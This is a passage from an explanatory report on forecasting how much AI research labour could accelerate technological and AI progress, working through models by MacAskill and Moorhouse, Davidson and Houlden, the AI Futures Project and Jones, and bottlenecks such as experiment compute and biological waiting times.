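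Steady growth is more realistic than a sudden 21.5-fold jump. If total effort starts at twice its old level and doubles every year, ten calendar years contain about 97 progress-years. This is consistent with the paper's calculation that effort must grow by around 100 per cent a year. If only the AI half doubles each year, and human labour stays at ten million researcher-years, the total is about 81 progress-years. Steady growth must also end at a higher level than an early jump, because most of the effort arrives late in the decade.

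By comparison, if AI labour kept growing 25-fold a year, the first year after parity would contain about 4.4 progress-years, and by the end of that year technology would be advancing about ten times as fast as before.

### Ten years of fivefold growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a conservative scenario, in which electricity shortages stop AI companies from increasing the computing power they use to train models. Better algorithms still raise efficiency 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware available for running AI systems doubles each year. The scenario includes no software feedback loop, in which AI systems would speed up the development of better AI. Multiplying the two gains gives fivefold growth a year, or about 10^7 times in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that even this growth, slower than the 25-fold rate, would bring "over three hundred years' worth" of technological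 development.

The formula for *Y* allows a direct check. If effort starts at its old level and grows fivefold a year, then after ten years

E = (5^7.5 − 1) / (0.75 × ln 5) ≈ 144,700

The product 0.03 *E* is about 4,340, and the natural logarithm of 4,341 is about 8.38. Dividing this logarithm by 0.03 gives 279 progress-years. The table follows the running example through the same decade, with AI labour starting equal to human labour and growing fivefold a year while human labour stays constant.

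| End of calendar year | Total effort (before parity = 1) | Progress-years so far | Progress-years in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 126 | 22 | 14 |
| 4 | 626 | 47 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,126 | 81 | 34 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 279 | 40 |

Including the human researchers barely changes the ten-year total, because AI labour is far larger than theirs by the end. If AI labour began at twice human labour, the total would be about 297.

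These figures are somewhat below 300, probably because MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated progress in annual steps. They report that productivity ends the decade at around 50 times its starting level. If growth is calculated in annual steps, with effort already five times higher throughout the first year, productivity ends at 49 times its starting level and the decade contains about 311 progress-years. With continuous growth, the figures are 33 times and 279 progress-years. The difference of about 30 progress-years is small compared with the uncertainty in the exponents.

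The annual pace settles at 40 progress-years because effort is then growing about 40 times as fast as it used to. Fivefold annual growth is a continuous rate of 161 per cent, compared with the usual 4 per cent. If λ and β stay at the values that fit the past, they affect how long the economy takes to reach this pace but not the pace itself. The growth rate of AI labour therefore matters more in the long run than its size at parity. In the paper's aggressive scenario, where AI labour grows 25-fold every year for a decade, the same calculation gives about 660 progress-years.

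### How the answer changes with crowding and depletion

The next table keeps fivefold annual growth and changes the exponents. In the rows that change only crowding, β falls in proportion, so the equation still fits past growth of 1.25 per cent a year. The rows with a β of 4.8 assume that ideas will run out faster than they did in the past.

| Assumption | λ | β | Pace at parity (before = 1) | Progress-years in ten calendar years |
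|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's values | 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 279 |
| Stronger crowding | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 218 |
| Much stronger crowding | 0.3 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 117 |
| Faster depletion | 0.75 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 151 |
| Stronger crowding and faster depletion | 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 91 |

The value of 0.3 matches the crowding in Forethought's simple model of AI research. Even with crowding that severe, the decade contains more than a century of progress. With λ at 0.5 and β at 4.8, it contains slightly less than a century.

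Ekerdt and Wu's correction for researchers' falling ability, by contrast, raises the estimate. In their data, the number of researchers grew by 2.6 per cent a year, but effort adjusted for ability grew by only about 1.4 per cent. If past progress needed less growth in effective effort, a large increase in effort would produce more progress. With λ at 0.75, ten years of fivefold growth would yield about 410 progress-years without the correction and about 700 with it.

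All of these results use exponents from past data, which may not hold for the far larger increases in effort assumed here. Between 1930 and 2015, research effort rose by a factor of a few tens and productivity roughly tripled. In the conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold and productivity 33-fold.

In a footnote they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that crowding gets worse as the AI population grows. This would happen because AIs would first take on the research tasks that are easy to divide among many workers, leaving the ones that are not. They represent this by making the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of effort. They set the function so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as it does with λ at 0.75, and they leave out depletion.

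A ten-million-fold rise in effort then makes technology advance about 13 times as fast as before. The paper concedes that with a result this close to ten the case "no longer seems clear", especially with depletion added. But technology reaches that pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, the pace rises steadily from 1 to 13 and averages about 7, so the decade contains only about 70 progress-years. Adding depletion with a β of 2.4 reduces the total to about 38.

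Changing the form of crowding therefore cuts the estimate from 279 progress-years to 38, which is a larger effect than any change of exponents in the table. Both versions fit the evidence on small increases in research effort, and no historical increase has been large enough to show which is more accurate. Even under the lower estimate, progress during the decade would be nearly four times as fast as usual.

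### Fodor's objections and the authors' reply

James Fodor, a researcher in cognitive science, published a detailed criticism of the argument in 2025, and one of the paper's two authors replied. Fodor first objected to MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort. Their figure for AI includes every gain in hardware and efficiency, but their figure for humans counts only the number of researchers. Fodor considered the comparison unfair because human researchers also get better computers and software each year.

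The objection weakens the claim that AI research effort grows 500 times as fast as human effort, which was already a poor guide to the pace of progress. That figure comes from dividing annual growth of 2,400 per cent by growth of 4 per cent. With continuous rates, which the idea production function uses, AI effort grows about 80 times as fast. The objection affects the estimate of progress-years less. If better tools had made effective human effort grow by 8 per cent a year in the past instead of 4, the conservative scenario would produce about 151 progress-years in a decade, roughly half the original estimate but still more than a century. The author's reply did not address this point.

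Fodor also argued that the sources of AI growth depend on each other. If algorithms improved more slowly, investors would probably spend less on training and running models, so all the growth factors could fall together. He added that many technologies, such as genome sequencing, improve quickly at first and then slow down.

The author agreed that nobody should assume the trends will continue, but replied that they had already lasted through many orders of magnitude. The computing power used to train models had grown about 100-million-fold since the introduction of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. New sources of improvement might also take over as older ones slowed. The web version of the paper acknowledges signs that enlarging the main training runs now brings smaller gains.

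The conservative scenario already assumes that training stops growing, but it still multiplies separate growth rates for efficiency and hardware. If both rates were halved on a logarithmic scale, effort would grow about 2.2-fold a year and the decade would contain about 103 progress-years. At a third of the assumed rates, effort would grow 1.7-fold a year and the total would be about 55. Fodor's objection therefore still matters in 2026, because a shared slowdown could prevent a century of progress in a decade even if AI research labour had reached parity.

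Fodor criticised the evidence on research returns used for the software feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on estimates from four areas of software, including computer vision and programs for solving logic problems. Fodor noted that these areas are much narrower than general research ability, that the two machine-learning estimates covered only ten and four years, and that the survey reporting the estimates included a warning about serious weaknesses in its methods. The author replied that returns need not diminish faster in a broad field than in a narrow one, since a narrow field may have fewer ideas to find, but also put the chance of an intelligence explosion from software alone at only about 40 per cent. The conservative estimate of 279 progress-years doesn't require such an explosion, but it depends on λ and β, for which the evidence is also thin.

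Some of Fodor's other evidence is out of date. He took the modest gains and high cost of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as a possible sign that progress was slowing. He also cited a new mathematics test on which the best model scored 25 per cent and the others less than 5 per cent, and said he knew of no case in which language models had significantly accelerated any part of scientific research. Since then AI systems have become far more capable and have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the old test scores and the lack of examples are no longer good reasons to doubt that AI can do original research.

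Fodor's broader point about tests has held up better. A high score on short, well-defined problems doesn't show that a system can choose research questions, work with other teams or run a laboratory. Progress in mathematics is only partial evidence about these abilities, because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment. Fodor expected unreliable systems, supply shortages and slow-moving organisations to spread the effects of AI over decades.

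The author accepted that the gap between test scores and practical usefulness was one of the main points of disagreement, and stated the central claim more cautiously than the paper had. MacAskill and Moorhouse had called a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not". In the reply, the author called a significant acceleration after parity "plausible, though not overwhelmingly likely", and thought it unlikely that technological progress would reach ten times its usual rate in all areas by 2030.

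The author also gave an example of how the tasks left to humans could limit the speedup. If AI did a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, and the researcher did the rest at the old speed, the whole job would go at most 25 per cent faster. The idea production function leaves out this limit because it treats AI labour as a full substitute for human labour. In the running example, the ten million researcher-years supplied by AI systems double research effort only if those systems can do nearly all of a researcher's job.

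## Estimating how far AI speeds up its own development

Unlike research into medicines, AI research yields a product that can itself do research. When a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the extra researchers can help find the next algorithm. The idea production function takes the growth of research effort as given, so it cannot describe this software feedback loop, in which the research produces part of that growth.

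Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought modelled the loop in August 2025. Their model starts when an AI company automates all of its research, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think at 30 times human speed. This raises research labour 900-fold, so a company with 10,000 human researchers would have nine million researcher-years of labour per calendar year, almost as much as the AI labour available to all of science in the running example.

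From that day on, the model holds hardware fixed, which probably understates progress, since companies would keep buying chips. It also assumes that nobody pauses to make the new systems safe, assess legal risks or understand what the AI researchers have done, which may overstate progress.

### How each doubling changes the time to the next

Let *S* be the level of AI software. *S* doubles when an improvement is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers that the company can run. Software then grows at the rate

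(dS/dt) / S = constant × (L^α C^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

*L* is research labour and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent α sets how much labour matters relative to experiments, and λ and β again stand for crowding and depletion. Since AI does all the research, *L* rises in proportion to *S*. Since *C* never changes, it becomes part of the constant. The growth rate is therefore proportional to S^(λα − β), so growth accelerates as *S* rises only if the gain from extra labour (λα) exceeds the loss from depletion (β).

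Davidson and Houlden write *p* for λα and *r* for λα/β, which gives a rule for the time that each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If *r* is 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before; if *r* is higher, it takes less time, and if *r* is lower, it takes more. With the model's central values, *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 1.2, each doubling at first takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. With *r* at 0.6 instead, it takes about 15 per cent more.

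If *r* stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good at a finite date, much as the research community became infinite in Solomonoff's equations. To avoid this, the model lowers *r* by the same amount at each doubling, so that *r* reaches zero when software reaches the limits of efficiency. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction, because returns might collapse long before software reaches those limits or hold up until it is close to them.

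### Where the parameter values come from

| Parameter | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to limits, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up rests partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly how much such AI systems would speed up AI progress, they gave factors from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this mean to 10 because they attribute only half of recent AI progress to software. When asked instead to estimate the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the same researchers gave answers that imply a factor of 28, almost three times the adjusted figure of 10.

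A second set of interviews came from the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The AI researchers interviewed expected to progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. From this and a few other assumptions, the project's forecasters estimated a speed-up of 21. Davidson and Houlden's own formula gives 15, but they settled on a central value of 8 because earlier and weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

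The best data on *r* come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which studied computer vision and estimated that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments to this estimate.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI systems more capable | 2.8 |
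| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are rough judgements, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. Without the first adjustment, the others would leave *r* at about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump. Newer data suggest that progress would speed up instead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports work by Ho and Whitfill that found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, although the data were limited and the models simplified.

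Estimating how much more efficient AI training can become before it reaches its limits involves the most guesswork. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28. On those figures, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and they widen this to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because human learning is inefficient. A human expert sees little data for a brain of that size, spends much of life on other subjects and often learns from poor explanations. The total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude far exceeds any measured gain. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 rose 100-fold in three years, and did not find a much larger gain over any period.

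### One calendar year in the model

The case in which *r* equals 1 can be worked out by hand. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, or four times a year. If automation makes software progress eight times as fast, software doubles every 11 days, or 32 times a year. That is eight years of software progress at the old rate. Since software accounted for only half of AI progress, those eight years equal four years of total AI progress. Fitting three years of AI progress into one would require software progress to be 6 times as fast, and fitting in ten years would require it to be 20 times as fast.

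This calculation keeps *r* at 1 all year, but the model lowers it as software improves. If the limits are 11 years of AI progress away, there is room for 88 doublings, so *r* falls by 1/88 with each doubling. The year then has about 24 doublings, or three years of AI progress instead of four. The table applies the model's rule at each doubling for other starting values, with *p* at 0.3 and the limits 11 years away.

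| Initial speed-up | Starting *r* | Years of AI progress in the first calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 10.3 |

Quadrupling the initial speed-up from 8 to 32 adds only about two years, because software approaches its limits sooner, which lowers *r*. Doubling *r* adds almost six years.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn at random from their ranges. At least three years of AI progress fitted into one calendar year in 57 per cent of the simulations, and at least ten years did in 18 per cent. They round these figures to about 60 and 20 per cent and advise readers not to trust the exact numbers. Two-thirds of the simulations that reached ten years did so within four months, so the fastest outcomes would leave governments much less than a year to react. Thirty years of progress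 in one year would require 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a new kind of AI.

Three years is also roughly the gap between GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, and the first ChatGPT. About three more years passed between ChatGPT and o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering.

A variant in which companies must retrain their models from scratch gives almost the same probabilities. In another, AI takes over research gradually, which is closer to what has happened since 2025. The chance of three years of progress in one year then hardly changes, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32 per cent. Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to this variant's higher *r* and more distant limits, which it uses because its simulations begin before AI has made the easier discoveries.

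### Forecasting by milestones

For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project listed a series of milestones, such as an AI that codes as well as the best human engineers and one that matches the best human researchers. It estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided that time by a speed-up that grew as AI improved. Suppose humans alone would need ten years, and the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 along the way. The gap would take two years at a constant speed-up of 5 and under five months at a constant 25. If the speed-up grows by a constant percentage with each step of progress, the gap takes about one year.

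The group replaced this method in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the old version for predicting automated coding treated a doubling of research speed as permanently doubling the growth rate of software efficiency, which ignores depletion. The old version also left out computing power for experiments. The new model includes research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI writes all the code, a company's chips limit how fast it can run experiments, and better taste helps it make more progress with each one.

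With forecaster Eli Lifland's parameters, these and other changes moved the predicted date of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. They also slowed progress after full automation. Each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before in the old model, but takes 1.2 times as long in the new model's median case if better taste is the only source of improvement. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, this ratio equals 2^(1/r − 1), so the change is like lowering *r* from about 2 to about 0.8.

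Successive doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the new AI Futures model's simulations, while Davidson and Houlden put the chance of acceleration at about 60 per cent. This difference matters less than it seems because the AI Futures model lets hardware keep growing, so progress can be fast even without a self-sustaining loop. Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) would follow automated coding within a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would do so within three years.

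Forecasts of when full automation will arrive have been much less stable. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* used 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and got a median of late 2032. Two months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the forecast for automated coding by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

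The largest revision came in November 2026, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration that large by November. In the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

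The median comes from such a small share of the simulations that it depends on combinations of parameters the forecasters had recently thought unlikely. They also could not determine why their model had gone wrong. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the update, accepts that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

A 1.7-fold acceleration of all AI progress also requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity. If software supplies half of progress and hardware grows at its usual rate, software must advance 2.4 times as fast. Under Davidson and Houlden's formula, with α at 0.5, researchers would have to think 5.8 times as fast if they had no extra chips for experiments. Their central case is an eightfold speed-up in software, which would make total AI progress 4.5 times as fast if hardware still grew at its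 usual rate.

### Whether computing power for experiments caps the gain

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and a 900-fold increase in researchers would leave each with a 900th as much computing power. Whether they could still make rapid progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, so extra labour always helps, though by less and less. If the elasticity is lower, labour and computing power are complements, and a fixed stock of chips eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

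The standard formula for combining the two, with equal weights, is

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

*R* is the combined research input. The table raises labour 900-fold, leaves computing power unchanged and ignores crowding.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input (before = 1) | Maximum with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 | none |
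| 1.25 | 88 | none |

A modest change in the elasticity therefore determines whether automating AI research doubles the input or multiplies it by 88. Erdil and Barnett (2025), whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Forethought counts a tenfold gain as one year of AI progress, so if they are right, the explosion would end after about one year's worth of progress, before it had compressed even two years into one.

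Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assembled data on research labour and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the formula to it. Labour and computing power came out as substitutes in the baseline version. They came out as complements in the other version, which accounted for the increasing computing power a company needs to run a full-scale experiment as the most advanced models grow. The data cannot show which version is right, because that depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models.

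Davidson and Houlden reply using the same fact about growing models. If the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, then past growth in computing power did not let companies run more of them, because each experiment grew too, yet software still improved quickly. Improvements made after the main training run also need fewer large experiments. Davidson and Houlden nevertheless lowered *r* from 4 to 3 to allow for the missing growth in computing power.

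The interviews about smaller computing budgets offer some support. If each tenfold cut slows a researcher by 40 per cent, a 900-fold cut leaves the researcher working at about 22 per cent of the original pace, and having 900 times as many researchers could more than make up for that. But the interviewees were judging a single tenfold cut, and someone who has worked with a tenth of the usual chips may have little idea what work would be like with a 900th.

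Better choices of experiments could also save computing power. If an AI with excellent research taste skips nine of every ten experiments a human team would have run, the effect resembles having ten times as many chips. Lifland expected companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments, but the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* leaves out this shift. How quickly taste improves is therefore a central uncertainty. The group estimated this rate from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

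Later models have not resolved the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds three more possible bottlenecks: human labour for tasks that AI cannot do, computing power for running AI researchers, and computing power for training their successors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, but only to work out when AI labour can replace human labour. It does not examine when a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop recursive self-improvement.

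In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the recent acceleration at Anthropic may show that chips matter more than labour. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and METR did not rule out that Anthropic had done so. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, AI progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI. Part of the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI could therefore be due to hardware, in which case a loop that ran on fixed hardware would be weaker than the 1.7-fold figure suggests.

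Naam gives a more pessimistic estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 marks a self-sustaining loop, its current strength would be 0.1 to 0.2. That is well below the lowest *r* that Davidson and Houlden considered, though the two scales may differ. Naam wrote in September 2026 and relied partly on the absence of any acceleration in AI progress. METR's findings weakened that argument two months later.

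*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Davidson and Houlden assume the same, since their β is above zero. Progress can still accelerate unless the difficulty rises faster than the AI workforce can compensate.

### Why years of AI progress are not years of technological progress

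A year of AI progress is a tenfold gain in effective compute, while a progress-year of technology as a whole is a 1.25 per cent rise in productivity. There is no fixed rate for converting one into the other, because better AI advances technology only through the research it goes on to do.

Suppose that four years of AI progress, close to the model's central result, arrive in the calendar year after parity, and that the improved systems work on science in general as soon as they exist. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold gain in effective compute brings about 3.75 times as much AI labour, so AI labour rises about 200-fold over the year. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for crowding and depletion, technology advances by about 11 progress-years. If crowding instead takes the logarithmic form, technology advances by only about three progress-years.

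Both figures assume that AI systems are as good at chemistry or engineering as at AI research. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, and that people who expect slow progress in other fields usually think the data AI systems would need there are hard to collect. The AI Futures forecasters call their own conversion from skill at AI research to general skill very rough. If skill at AI research doesn't carry over to other fields, an AI company could make four years of AI progress in one year while materials science gained very few capable researchers.

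## Allowing for experiments, trials and factories that take fixed time

The idea production function has labour as its only input and leaves out the time spent waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, so it is likely to overestimate progress in any field that depends on experiments. To correct an estimate, we need to know the share of research time that cannot be shortened by faster thinking.

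### Amdahl's law

The earlier formula for an AI's speed on a task that is partly waiting has a name in computer science, Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl used it in 1967 to show how little extra processors help a program whose steps must run in order. If a share *f* of the work takes fixed time and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and for 10 of those weeks the researchers wait for cells to grow. AI researchers at ten times human speed finish the other 90 weeks of work in 9, so the project takes 19 weeks and goes 5.3 times as fast. At a hundred times human speed, it takes just under 11 weeks. Even if the researchers' own work took no time, the 10 weeks of growth would remain, so the project can go at most ten times as fast.

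| Share of time that is fixed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The same formula gives a rough correction for progress-years if *s* is the pace from the idea production function. The correction is small at parity, where fixing a tenth of research time lowers the starting pace only from 1.7 to 1.6, but it grows as the AI workforce grows. In the scenario where AI labour increases fivefold a year, ten calendar years contained 279 progress-years before the correction. The total falls to about 210 if 1 per cent of research time is fixed, about 68 at 10 per cent, and about 34 at 25 per cent.

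Therefore, if a tenth of all research time is fixed, no number of AI researchers can make a century of progress in a decade. This correction is crude because it assumes that every advance needs its share of waiting and that nobody finds a way around it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for physical limits by adding tenfold extra effort. That may be enough to make up for scarce equipment, but not for fixed waits, which no amount of effort can shorten.

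### A biomedical project, phase by phase

Biomedicine has one of the more detailed estimates of how much research time is fixed. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. They split a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results, and counted only running experiments as physical work. They chose a speed-up factor of 2 for every task with the AI of 2025. For a much more advanced AI with robotic laboratories, they chose 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical ones.

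Their worked example is a three-year project, about the length of a doctorate.

| Phase | Without AI | AI of 2025 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | 24 months | 12 months | 0.24 months |
| Laboratory work | 9 months | 4.5 months | 0.36 months |
| Biological waiting | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 36 months | 19.5 months | 3.6 months |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.8 | 10 |

The share of the project's time spent waiting for biological processes grows from a twelfth to five-sixths. Even if everything else were instantaneous, the project would be only twelve times faster. If the advanced AI did the thinking but people still did the laboratory work by hand, the project would take about a year.

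The factors of 100 and 25 come from favourable cases. One AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, a task that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. By contrast, a robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, which is only 1.7 times faster. Some of the physical factors measure output instead of speed. A mobile robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate, partly by handling 16 samples at once. Running samples in parallel helps a team with hundreds of independent experiments, but it helps much less when each experiment depends on the last.

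The example also assumes that committees and journals would work a hundred times faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and that peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. If both still took this long, the three-year project would take 9 to 12 months, a three- or fourfold speedup instead of a tenfold one. Researchers can avoid some of this delay by building on results before a journal publishes them, but they cannot start a study on patients before an ethics committee approves it.

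Eight senior biomedical researchers judged the advanced factors against projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered the question thought a hundredfold gain in designing experiments was too high, and seven of the eight said the same about generating hypotheses. They found large gains more plausible for ethics approval and writing papers. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. The sample was small, and none of the researchers had worked with the kind of AI they were asked to imagine.

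### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Amdahl's law takes the fixed share as given. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, instead asks how a laboratory would divide a fixed budget between people and machines as AI improves. In his model, the gain depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks.

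The parameter θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks by determining how the outputs of the tasks are averaged. At θ = 1 they form an ordinary average, so brilliant work on one task makes up for poor work on another. At θ = −1 they form a harmonic mean, the kind of average behind Amdahl's law, and the weakest tasks matter most. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ at about −1 in the median field, although they compared contributions from different people, not from machines. Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

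With θ at −1 and an AI that is infinitely productive at its tasks, the model reduces to

gain = 1/u²

where *u* is the share of the research budget that originally went on tasks the AI cannot do. Labour takes about two-thirds of research spending. If AI takes over a quarter of researchers' tasks as well as all the machine tasks, *u* is a half and progress goes 4 times as fast. If it takes over 90 per cent of researchers' tasks, *u* is one-fifteenth and the gain is 225. But if AI replaces only half of the existing machine tasks and none of the human ones, the gain is just 1.44. For a tenfold gain, AI must take over slightly more than half of what researchers now do, however intelligent it is.

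A gain of 225 exceeds the limit of 15 that Amdahl's law gives when one-fifteenth of the work remains. The other factor of 15 arises because the laboratory moves its whole budget to the remaining tasks, and the model assumes that 15 times the money gets them done 15 times as fast. This assumption is reasonable for washing glassware or screening compounds, but it fails for steps such as growing a tumour in a mouse, where the Amdahl limit of 1/u, here 15, is better.

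Laboratory biology shows how much this matters. The eight researchers surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues spent 73 per cent of their project time on cognitive work. Suppose AI takes over that share of researchers' tasks and leaves people the other 27 per cent, so that *u* is 0.27 × 2/3, or 0.18. With Jones's illustrative assumption that machines already do half of all research tasks, the gain is

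1 / (0.18 + 0.58/√m)²

where *m* is how many times more productive the machines become. If they become 10 times more productive, biology goes 7.6 times as fast. At 100 times the gain is 18, and the limit is 31. If extra money cannot speed up the remaining laboratory work, however, the limit is 1/0.18, or 5.6. The estimate for the same field therefore ranges from less than 6 to 31, depending on whether the laboratory work is slow for lack of staff and equipment or slow because cells are.

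### Amodei's compressed century

Jones took the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and research short of data or time may likewise gain little from more intelligence. Amodei nevertheless forecast that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century".

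He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. Many could also have been made sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large group of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

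Amodei limited his estimate to a tenfold gain because experiments and new instruments need a minimum number of rounds, each with its own delay. He was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, but was open to a thousand years in five to ten. These views are compatible if the delays postpone the first results but thousands of projects go through them at the same time.

The CRISPR case is good evidence that an important idea can go unnoticed for decades, but weaker evidence about how many such ideas remain, because we know only of those that somebody eventually found. A commenter in an online discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, made the opposite criticism, that Amodei seems to assume AI will stop slightly above the level of the smartest people. In a footnote, Amodei says he expects AI to build better AI, but with less effect than people might imagine,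 because intelligence has diminishing returns.

Amodei expected clinical trials to speed up too. He argued that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a very large study. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked well and won approval in nine months. In a later interview he suggested that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Asimov Press, 2026) that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10 per cent of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that figure, but a trial team must still recruit a thousand patients and follow them long enough to see side effects.

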